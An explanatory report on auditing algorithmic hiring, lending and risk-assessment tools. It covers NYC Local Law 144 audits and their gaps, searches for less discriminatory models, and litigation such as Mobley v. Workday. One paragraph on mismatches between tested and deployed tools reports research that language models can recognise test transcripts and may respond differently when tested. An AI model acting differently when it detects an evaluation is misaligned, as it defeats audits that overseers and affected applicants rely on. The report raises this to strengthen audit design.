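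Results from one county can't establish how judges elsewhere behave, but these are not unusual. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that AI aids have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing decisions. A small average effect can still hide large effects in opposite directions, as it did in Virginia's courts, so an auditor should report results for each group and, if there are enough cases, each judge.

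### Prison staff who adjust the inputs

Counting overrides also misses people who change the answers that go into a score. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2022) studied a machine learning version of a prison risk tool in *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment*. They disguised the tool's name, but its 43 risk factors and six-monthly assessments match RisCanvi's. They recruited 393 people online and 54 students and professionals in data science, criminology and related fields. Each participant predicted the risk of violent reoffending in 11 partly artificial cases. Most then saw the tool's prediction and could revise their own.

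The online participants revised 26 percent of their predictions, the data scientists 13 percent and the experts in criminology and prisons 37 percent. Predictions generally became more accurate after people saw the tool's result, though few of the improvements were statistically significant. Only 29 experts took part, and their answers did not affect anyone's liberty.

In discussions, staff who used the real tool said they sometimes raised one risk factor and lowered another until the final score matched what they thought the person deserved. Eticas found that Catalan staff altered RisCanvi's result in less than 5 percent of cases, but this low rate doesn't show that they deferred to the tool. Staff who have already adjusted the risk factors to get the score they want have no need to override it. An auditor could look for such adjustments by having two professionals rate the same prisoner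 independently, or by checking whether scores cluster just below a cutoff.

### Recruiters who see biased recommendations

Recruiters seem easier to influence than judges, at least in the laboratory. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) had 528 people choose candidates for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. The main candidates were equally qualified white and nonwhite men, whose names and memberships signaled their race. Each participant had one scenario without AI advice, one with neutral advice from a simulated AI system, and two with advice that favored one group.

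Across 1,526 scenarios, people chose white and nonwhite candidates at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice. When the AI favored a group, people favored it too, up to 90 percent of the time, whether the advice matched common racial stereotypes or contradicted them. Even people who thought the advice was poor or unimportant sometimes followed it. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job.

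The experiment is strong evidence that a human reviewer isn't a reliable safeguard, but the 90 percent figure would probably be lower in a real office. Participants had little time and the candidates were equally good, so they lost nothing by following the AI. They also didn't have to work with the people they chose. A better test would include cases where the AI recommends a clearly weaker candidate.

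A study of real recruiters in Denmark was more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyzed 58,765 searches for candidates at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, recruiters could view an AI system's list of candidates before searching the database themselves, or skip the list. The study compared how often qualified men and women were selected. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI did, and recruiters who viewed the AI's list before searching produced the fairest lists.

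Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from its recruiters, while Wilson and colleagues made race obvious. The Danish recruiters also ran their own searches, so they weren't just approving or rejecting what the AI offered. Either difference could explain the better result. (Hiding identity has limits, though. California prosecutors must make initial charging decisions from police reports with race, names and skin color removed, but Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, found that location and other details the state leaves in still help to predict a suspect's race.)

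The recruiters at Jobindex chose when to use the AI's list, often according to the industry and how hard the job was to fill. The jobs they used it for may already have had a more balanced pool of suitable men and women. An employer could test whether the list itself makes a difference by copying the Dane County design, showing recruiters the list for a random half of its vacancies and comparing whom they contact in each half.

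## How a biased tool can pass its audit

A biased tool can pass an audit without anyone cheating, because an audit answers only certain questions about certain data. The company under audit often pays for the work and helps choose the questions, so it can also steer the auditor toward the ones it expects to pass. A reader should check six things before relying on an audit report:

| Question | Good sign | Warning sign |
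|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | A regulator, a neutral fund, or the company in full before it saw the findings | The company can hold back payment or switch to a friendlier auditor |
| Who chose the scope? | The auditor, or both sides in a published agreement | The report doesn't list what it left out |
| Which version did the auditor test? | A version number and dates of use | Only the product's name |
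| On whose data? | Recent applicants to the lender or employer in question | Invented data, or other companies' applicants |
| With what measure? | Pass rates at the cutoff the deployer really uses | A measure unrelated to how the deployer decides |
| Who can check the result? | Anyone, from published counts and methods | Nobody outside the company |

The best evidence on how audits work in practice comes from hiring, where New York City has required them since 2023.

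### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calls it the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to hire or promote people, but not to the vendors that build the tools.

Every year, an independent auditor must calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates can ask for a different process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but a bad impact ratio is not a violation.

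Employers decide for themselves whether New York City's AI hiring law covers them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Suppose two employers use the same résumé screener. One gives its score 40 percent of the weight and splits the rest equally between experience and an interview, so it needs an audit. The other gives the score 30 percent and experience 40 percent, so it doesn't need one.

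### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In late 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5 percent) had posted an audit.

The other 95 percent were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such tool, and others may have decided that theirs wasn't covered. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and one said it had stopped using these tools for New York jobs. Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so shops and warehouses may behave differently.

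Only nine of the 386 posted impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that rule. Some auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. One employer had taken down a report that showed ratios below 0.8.

Employers with bad results have a good reason to keep them private. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is about $550,000 a year, and a discrimination suit could cost far more, with the posted audit as evidence. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If the other 60 all post their results but only five of the 40 do, the public sees five bad results out of 65, or 8 percent. The evidence that this happened in New York is suggestive but not conclusive, because it rests mainly on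 interviews.

### What the posted audits tested

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, which makes it more likely that at least one will fall below that level.

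Many of the audits revealed little about the employer that posted them. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real candidates, but 16 percent used test data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. Some auditors generated the candidates' scores at random. Random scores favor no group, whatever the real tool does, so these audits could not have detected bias in the tool.

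The law also lets employers that use the same tool combine their records. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports that appeared to share results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. A JetBlue applicant could not tell from the company's audit how the tools had treated JetBlue's own applicants.

Missing data caused the most widespread problem. In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants had no race or sex on record, and the auditors left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If the tool selected a of the n known members of a group, and x more applicants have no race on record, the group's true selection rate must lie in this range:

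a ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Black and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 of 200 and the ratio would be 0.45. If the tool selected them all instead, the ratio would be 1.45.

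With these extreme assumptions, 70 percent of the ratios in the audits could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28 percent when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others. The second figure is more realistic, though the researchers still assumed the worst about whom the tool selected.

One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards even when most applicants had no race or sex on record. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been too lenient, or its clients may have posted only the audits that ended in a pass.

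### The State Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly by waiting for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff had phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer.

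The department had also checked 32 companies with posted audits and found one problem. State staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the posting of results. City staff had not used their own formal procedure or consulted the city's technology office. Nobody had yet confirmed the 17 potential violations, but the review also could not count employers that should have posted an audit and hadn't, because it covered only companies that had posted one.

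The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The first point is weak, because an agency that relies on complaints and loses most of them will see little evidence whether or not violations are widespread. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to review audits more thoroughly and to ask for demonstrations of tools, but declined to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint or to study why so few people complained. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits if employers also expect stricter enforcement.

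The department has since gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the FTC. The firm advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools now. But much of Levine's early work has been on prices and subscriptions, so it is unclear how much of the new capacity will go to hiring audits.

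### The 2021 audit of pymetrics

A Northeastern University team audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020, and its audit was more thorough than anything Local Law 144 requires. The team included Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, two of the academics who had challenged the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in court.

*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes the terms of the audit. Pymetrics funded it through a grant to the university, paid in full before the team delivered its findings. The team published the contract, the confidentiality agreement and the budget. It could publish bad results, but had to give the company 30 days to fix any problem first. It didn't tell pymetrics which tests it would run. The confidentiality agreement covered the code, data and internal manuals, and the team removed the section on model training from its public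 report at the company's request. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, a conference paper by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, including four pymetrics employees, gives a less detailed account.

The team mainly examined whether Pymetrics checked every model against the four-fifths rule before release, as it claimed. They read the code behind seven finished models, five of which Pymetrics had picked at random from recent work. They spent most of their time on another of the seven, which came with its full data. The code calculated impact ratios correctly for two sexes and five racial groups, and the models did not use race or sex as inputs. When the team supplied training data designed to produce a biased model, the system either removed the bias or failed to produce a model that passed the check. An employee could still have released an unchecked model, so the company relied on a checklist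 of more than 100 questions and a second reviewer, which the team considered a reasonable safeguard.

The team also found a possible source of bias that might not have shown up in pymetrics' ratios. When a player skipped part of a game, the company filled the gap with the median value for all players. Some racial groups had more gaps than others, and groups played differently, so the median might suit one group better than another. The team filled the gaps by other methods and tested the model again. The model still passed the four-fifths rule, even with the cutoff set so that only the top 20 percent of scores would pass.

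The team concluded that pymetrics had passed, but listed qualifications. It had agreed not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. Pymetrics had been interested in testing combinations, but feared a legal dispute if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators didn't require. The audit also didn't cover versions customized for particular clients, how the company rechecks models already in use, or whether the games predict job performance.

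The test data limited the audit even more. Pymetrics checked each model on past players from its database, with equal numbers from each group, rather than on the people who later applied for the job. The audit is good evidence that the company ran the check it advertised, but weak evidence about how the models treated real applicants. The 2026 study of pymetrics data found adverse impact on Black applicants at about a tenth of the positions it could test.

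### The argument over cooperative audits

Christo Wilson and colleagues defend working with the company because outsiders could not have read the code without its consent, and few companies will open their systems without protection for trade secrets. They also defend being paid for the audit, arguing that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them and universities would rely on unpaid students. Agreeing on the criteria in advance gives both sides a clear standard for success.

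Critics worry about "audit washing", in which a company uses a narrow audit to make a product look better than it is, and about auditors who come to depend on the industry. Wright and colleagues note that companies are also more willing to share data when they expect a good result, so published cooperative audits will tend to cover the better tools. Because pymetrics paid in advance, it could not punish this team for a bad finding, but an auditor who hopes for work from the next company is still under pressure.

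The defenders are right that cooperation can let auditors answer questions about code that outsiders can't. But the critics have the better argument about what a pass means to the public, because people will usually hear that a tool passed without hearing what the auditor agreed not to test.

### When the tool in use differs from the tool in the test

An audit under Local Law 144 can be up to a year old, and a vendor may have updated its model several times since. Gerchick and colleagues compared 13 reports from 2023 with the same employers' reports from 2024. The reports lacked version numbers, so they could not tell whether a changed ratio came from a new model or new applicants.

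The same model can produce a different impact ratio at another employer. Suppose a model passes 60 percent of applicants who have a driver's license and 30 percent of those who don't. At one employer, equal shares of men and women have a license, so the impact ratio is 1. At another, 90 percent of the men and 40 percent of the women have one, so 57 percent of the men and 42 percent of the women pass, a ratio of 0.74.

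An audit's result also depends on the cutoff it uses. For tools that score candidates, Local Law 144 audits compare the share of each group that scores above the median, though many employers interview far fewer than half of their applicants. Suppose an employer has equal numbers of white and Black applicants, both groups' scores follow a bell curve, and the white average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54 percent of white and 46 percent of Black applicants score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top tenth, the rates are 11.7 and 8.3 percent, a ratio of 0.71, but the posted audit would still show 0.85.

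Language models may also recognize that a case is artificial and respond differently. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. Newer models are probably better at it. The experiment doesn't show that a hiring model treats groups more equally when it recognizes a test. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps between groups when they added realistic details about the employer. The models may have been less likely to recognize those cases as tests, but the details may also have changed the decisions in other ways. An auditor can reduce the risk by using real applications in the format the employer normally sends.

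### Safeguards, their costs and the evidence for them

Recording the exact version tested is the cheapest safeguard. The vendor can keep a copy of the model and publish its hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does. The deployer should also record its own settings and cutoff. This costs little beyond storage, except for employers that rent a language model, since the provider may retire the version they tested. A written description isn't enough, as Dribia showed when it found that RisCanvi's code and documentation gave different cutoffs.

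The auditor can then check the tested model against the deployer's decision log. If the model reproduces all 300 decisions in a sample the auditor draws at random from the log, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of logged decisions would differ. With a language model, the auditor must allow for mismatches caused by noise. The main costs are staff time and the secure storage of personal data, which California employers already have to keep. The best evidence for comparing tests with real use comes from cars. Researchers at West Virginia University found that some diesel Volkswagens polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory. Their findings led regulators to uncover the company's cheating.

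Unannounced tests show how a system works when nobody has prepared for an inspection. The Comptroller's calls to the 311 hotline revealed how many complaints were misdirected, which a review of written procedures would not have done. Such tests take staff time, and fake applications also waste recruiters' time. They also carry the legal risks of testing without permission, unless a contract or a law allows them.

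Publishing the test protocol costs almost nothing, but a vendor that sees it early could adjust its tool to pass. The auditor can instead deposit a dated copy with a third party and release it with the results. There is some evidence from medicine that committing to a protocol in advance matters. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large, publicly funded American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when researchers did not have to register their main outcome in advance, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with two of 25 afterward. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the drop.

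Accreditation would let a regulator exclude incompetent auditors, but it requires a licensing body, whose fees could drive out small firms and academics. It also does little about the conflict of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire approved auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in which they randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than bias. Still,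 the experiment supports changing who picks and pays the auditor more strongly than it supports licensing alone.

Researchers also need a legal right to see audits and data. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. That would be cheap and would have saved the researchers most of their searching. Access to the decision records would cost more, because someone has to remove identities and run a secure system. The benefit would also be greater, since the 2026 pymetrics study was possible only because the company agreed to share its data, and a legal right would also cover vendors that refuse.

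## From an audit finding to a remedy and to liability

Once an auditor has traced a gap between groups to a particular model, the owner can often replace that model with one that predicts about as well and has a smaller gap. Lawyers call the replacement a less discriminatory alternative. In a disparate impact case, it is also evidence against a firm that refused to use it.

### Searching for a fairer model

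Alternatives often exist because many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Two models may each be right about 80 percent of applicants but wrong about different people, and the one whose mistakes fall less heavily on Black applicants will have the smaller gap. The search goes like this:

1. Choose the measure of accuracy, the measure of the gap, and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy.
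2. Train hundreds or thousands of models with different inputs, training samples and settings, without giving any of them race as an input.
3. Run each model on applicants it hasn't seen and calculate its accuracy and gap.
4. Plot accuracy against the gap and discard every model that another one beats on both.
5. Choose from the rest, and check the choice on a further set of applicants, since the best-looking of 1,000 models probably owes something to luck.

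Suppose a lender has 8,000 white and 2,000 Black applicants and can fund 6,000 loans. It earns $1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $5,000 on each default. Three models remain after the fourth step:

| | Model A (in use) | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.760 | 0.757 | 0.735 |
| White applicants approved | 5,120 (64%) | 4,960 (62%) | 4,800 (60%) |
| Black applicants approved | 880 (44%) | 1,040 (52%) | 1,200 (60%) |
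| Impact ratio | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Defaults | 300 | 306 | 360 |
| Profit | $4.20 million | $4.16 million | $3.84 million |

Switching from A to B cuts the gap from 20 points to 10 and costs $36,000, or $3,600 a point. Switching from B to C closes the rest of the gap but costs another $324,000, or $32,400 a point.

B's six extra defaults could easily be due to chance. Suppose A and B each approve 400 people whom the other rejects, and 40 of A's 400 default, compared with 46 of B's. Dividing the difference by the square root of the total number of defaults, 6 ÷ √86, gives a z-score of 0.6, far below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. C's 60 extra defaults are too many to attribute to chance. In practice, the lender has never lent to the people whom only B approves, so it has to estimate their defaults, for example from credit bureau records of how they repaid other lenders.

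How much accuracy a firm must give up is an open question. Title VII requires an "equally effective" alternative, and until 2026 the official commentary on Regulation B referred to a business need that "cannot reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means. Neither phrase specifies a percentage. A strict reading, under which B fails because it earns slightly less, is hard to defend when the lender can't tell B's losses from A's.

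Whether a lender accepts C also depends on how it measures performance. C's AUC is 3.3 percent lower than A's and its profit is 8.6 percent lower, so a lender with a 5 percent tolerance would accept C based on AUC but reject it based on profit.

### What lenders do in practice

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about how US lenders test their models. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a dedicated team for this work, but the methods varied greatly.

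Most of those who described a search used drop-one analysis, in which the lender removes one input, retrains the model and sees whether the gap shrinks. This works poorly for a model with hundreds of inputs, because the remaining inputs can usually substitute for the missing one. A few lenders trained thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest one that performed within 1 to 2 percent of the original. Others accepted no loss of performance. One interviewee had heard modelers argue that a change of 0.000001 in the AUC was meaningful.

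Two interviewees thought this was inconsistent. One pointed out that firms may let a model's performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before retraining it, yet refuse a similar loss to reduce a gap between groups. This is a good argument, but a lender could answer that it tolerates gradual decline because retraining is expensive, whereas it can avoid choosing the weaker of two new models.

Fair lending teams can only advise executives, who decide whether to adopt the fairer model and may keep the original and accept the legal risk. One bank lawyer said the bank often didn't test models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them. Several interviewees described searches for fairer models done mainly to produce a file that would satisfy a regulator.

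The interviewees said that routine inspections by regulators drove this work far more than the threat of lawsuits did, so the recent federal retreat from disparate impact is especially damaging to it. The interviews took place before the CFPB changed Regulation B, so current practice may already be weaker. Black and colleagues interviewed nobody from smaller lenders, and the interviewees may have described their employers' programs too favorably.

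### The Upstart dispute

The best-documented argument over an alternative involves Upstart, an online lender whose model uses information about applicants' education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, compared loan quotes for hypothetical applicants who differed only in their university. A graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would have paid about $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the study's method but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its lending.

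The monitor published four reports between 2021 and 2024. It found no input that acted as a proxy for race, but it did find a substantial gap in approvals between Black and white applicants. It then looked for alternative models and found that they could narrow the gap with some loss of accuracy. Upstart would not accept that loss, and the monitorship ended in an impasse.

The monitor favored judging a loss of accuracy against the statistical uncertainty in the model's performance, much like the comparison of A and B above. This is more sensible than zero tolerance, but it makes the outcome depend on how much data the lender has. With millions of loans, even a trivial loss becomes statistically significant, so the largest lenders could reject almost any alternative. A small lender might have to accept a much less accurate model because its data were too noisy to show the loss. Setting a limit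 in dollars or extra defaults before the search would avoid both problems.

### When repairing a gap means using race

A firm needs data on race to measure a racial gap. Using those data to close the gap may be disparate treatment, depending largely on when the firm uses them.

The clearest violation is changing people's results by race. In the 1980s, state employment offices ranked Black and Hispanic applicants on a federal aptitude test only against others in their own group. Congress banned this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, along with separate cutoffs and any other adjustment of employment test results by race or sex. An employer with a biased résumé screener therefore can't add five points to every Black applicant's score.

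In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out all the results of its written and oral exams for promoting firefighters. On the captain's exam, 16 of 25 white candidates passed, as did 3 of 8 Black and 3 of 8 Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59 for both groups. No Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion to captain or lieutenant. The city feared a disparate impact suit and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

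The Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four. It held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. Besides a low impact ratio, the city needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with a smaller impact. An employer that discovers a gap after scoring real applicants should therefore gather evidence on both points before it discards the results.

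The Court added that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. Supporters of the search for alternatives rely on this passage. The law professor Pauline Kim argued in 2022 that many uses of race in building a model are not disparate treatment, and Black and colleagues agree. In the example above, model B treats applicants with identical files the same, whatever their race. No applicant has earned a place under model A and then lost it, as the New Haven firefighters had.

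Opponents answer that the lender chose B because of its racial effect, which the lender's own records of the search would show. With a fixed number of loans, B approves 160 fewer white applicants than A. The Office of Legal Counsel's worry about racial balancing applies here too.

The closest precedent may be a case about Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia. In 2020 the school adopted a race-blind admissions policy, partly to become more diverse, and the share of offers going to Asian American students fell from 73 to 54 percent. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, over a dissent by Justices Alito and Thomas.

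Kim has the better reading of Ricci, but the current Supreme Court might not follow it. A firm faces less legal risk if it compares models before using any of them on real applicants and can give a reason other than race for each change. Removing an input that doesn't predict default is easier to defend than adjusting a model until it reaches a target ratio.

Many lenders avoid the risk by keeping race data away from the people who build models. Black and colleagues describe modelers who learned that their model had failed a test but weren't allowed to see the results, so they had to guess at the fix. One bank gave its modelers a tool that estimated the gap without revealing anyone's race. The bank limited the number of runs because someone who ran the tool 150 times could infer the demographic information.

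### Who is liable, the employer or the vendor?

An employer is liable for a discriminatory tool much as it is for a discriminatory recruiter. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC suit alleging that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant had noticed the problem by applying twice with different birth dates, which amounts to a paired test. According to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims.

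The main issue in Mobley v. Workday is whether the vendor is also liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software, and every one rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of the employer, and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination have similar wording. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco held that Workday could be an agent if employers had given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* recounts that, before ruling, she asked who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that screened out everyone from historically Black colleges. If vendors could never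 be agents, the vendor would escape a claim of intentional discrimination, and the employer might too if it didn't know about the filter.

The judge dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination and his theory that Workday was an employment agency, but kept his disparate impact claims. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she relied on the number and timing of his rejections, some of which came within an hour of his application and outside business hours. That was enough to let the case continue, though it would be weak evidence at trial.

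Agency normally requires the employer to control the agent, but employers can't see inside Workday's software. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that the right to control is enough, even if the employer rarely uses it. An employer can switch a feature off, audit its output, overrule it or cancel the contract. Chang would not treat a vendor as an agent if it supplies only a database with no scoring. This distinction is workable, and it means that an auditor's evidence of how much weight the score carries matters to the vendor's liability as well as the employer's.

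### The Workday collective and the motion to break it up

On May 16, 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim as a group, called a collective. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) rests on the allegation that Workday applied one policy to all of them, using its AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but the judge replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

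This first step required only plausible allegations, and its only effect was to let the plaintiffs invite others to join. In July 2025 the judge extended the group to people scored by HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024. More than 15,000 people have joined.

Workday lost several more rulings in 2026. In March the judge held that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

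The ruling of June 22, 2026 may matter most to other vendors. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that the judge let even applicants who live outside California bring claims under the state's employment discrimination law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. Under that law, a vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. The judge also kept a disability claim alleging that the software could infer illness from signs such as medical leave. But she struck a theory that Workday was liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants, and dismissed one plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

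On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability. A hearing on both is set for March 9, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which summarizes the filings, lists Workday's main arguments:

- For most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them at all.
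- Two companies built the three features at issue, and each customer decides whether to switch them on.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data had no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not.

The first and third arguments are serious because the second step requires evidence rather than allegations. The last argument is weaker than it looks. People join such a suit because employers rejected them, so their accounts would be similar whether or not the software was biased.

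A better test would follow the same employers over time. Suppose that before an employer switches a feature on, 10 percent of applicants over 40 and 12 percent of younger ones get interviews. Afterward, the rate for applicants over 40 falls to 7 percent and the rate for younger ones stays the same, so the impact ratio drops from 0.83 to 0.58. If the ratio stays steady over the same period at similar employers without the feature, the feature is the likely cause of the drop.

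If Workday wins, the 15,000 would have to sue individually, which few could afford. The judge would not have decided whether the software discriminates.

### The Earnest settlement

State regulators can act without assembling a class. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its underwriting. The state's attorney general, Andrea Campbell, alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Until 2023 a separate rule automatically rejected applicants without at least a green card. The state also said that Earnest had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons.

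Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using the college default rate and the immigration rule, test its models regularly, set up a team to oversee them, and report to the attorney general. The college rate resembles the education data that had drawn attention to Upstart five years earlier, so lenders that use similar inputs have had ample warning.

The settlement is a limited precedent because no court ruled on the evidence and the public documents don't give the size of the gaps. It does show that a state can use its own consumer protection law to treat a failure to test as part of the violation.

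### Can a court see the audit?

A company that tests its own tool may create the best evidence against itself. An internal report showing an impact ratio of 0.6 gives an applicant the first step of a disparate impact case, and a list of fairer models the company rejected may supply the third. If managers read the report and did nothing, their inaction could also help prove intent. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing that the law doesn't require could add to a firm's legal risk.

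Companies respond by having lawyers run the tests, so that attorney-client privilege protects the results. This worked for Workday, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge refused to make the company hand over its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data, the purpose was legal advice, and nobody had submitted the results to a regulator. The judge also held that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning its testing in a public fact sheet.

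The next month Workday told HR Dive, "We rigorously test our products." The public can't check that statement. A company shouldn't be able to reassure customers with tests it refuses to show to the people suing it, and a better rule would treat a public claim about the results as a waiver.

Legal privilege covers the lawyers' analysis but not the underlying facts, so plaintiffs can run their own tests if they can get the data. In Mobley v. Workday, the plaintiffs asked for the records of applicants to Workday's customers. The magistrate judge held that Workday doesn't control those records, though some of the customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She did order Workday to produce reports on the makeup of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

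Privilege also limits the company's own use of the test results. If engineers use them to improve the product, the tests look more like ordinary business activity and may lose protection. A company that cites a good result in its defense will usually have to disclose the bad ones on the same subject.

A federal statute gives lenders a narrower privilege. It covers tests that create new information, such as sending in paired testers, but applies only if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. It does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, so it excludes most audits of models.

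### Safe harbors for companies that test

Some lawmakers would protect a company from liability if it tests its tools and fixes what it finds. Since 2018, Massachusetts has given employers a defense to equal pay claims if they have reviewed their pay in good faith within the past three years and made reasonable progress on unjustified gaps. A Texas AI law in force since January 2026 gives a defense to companies that discover their own violation through testing, including red-teaming. But the law forbids only intentional discrimination, so few companies will need the defense for a disparate impact.

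The case for a safe harbor is that it would remove an incentive not to audit. At present, a firm that never tests its tools for bias has no damaging report to hand over. Protection would also let engineers see and use the audit results.

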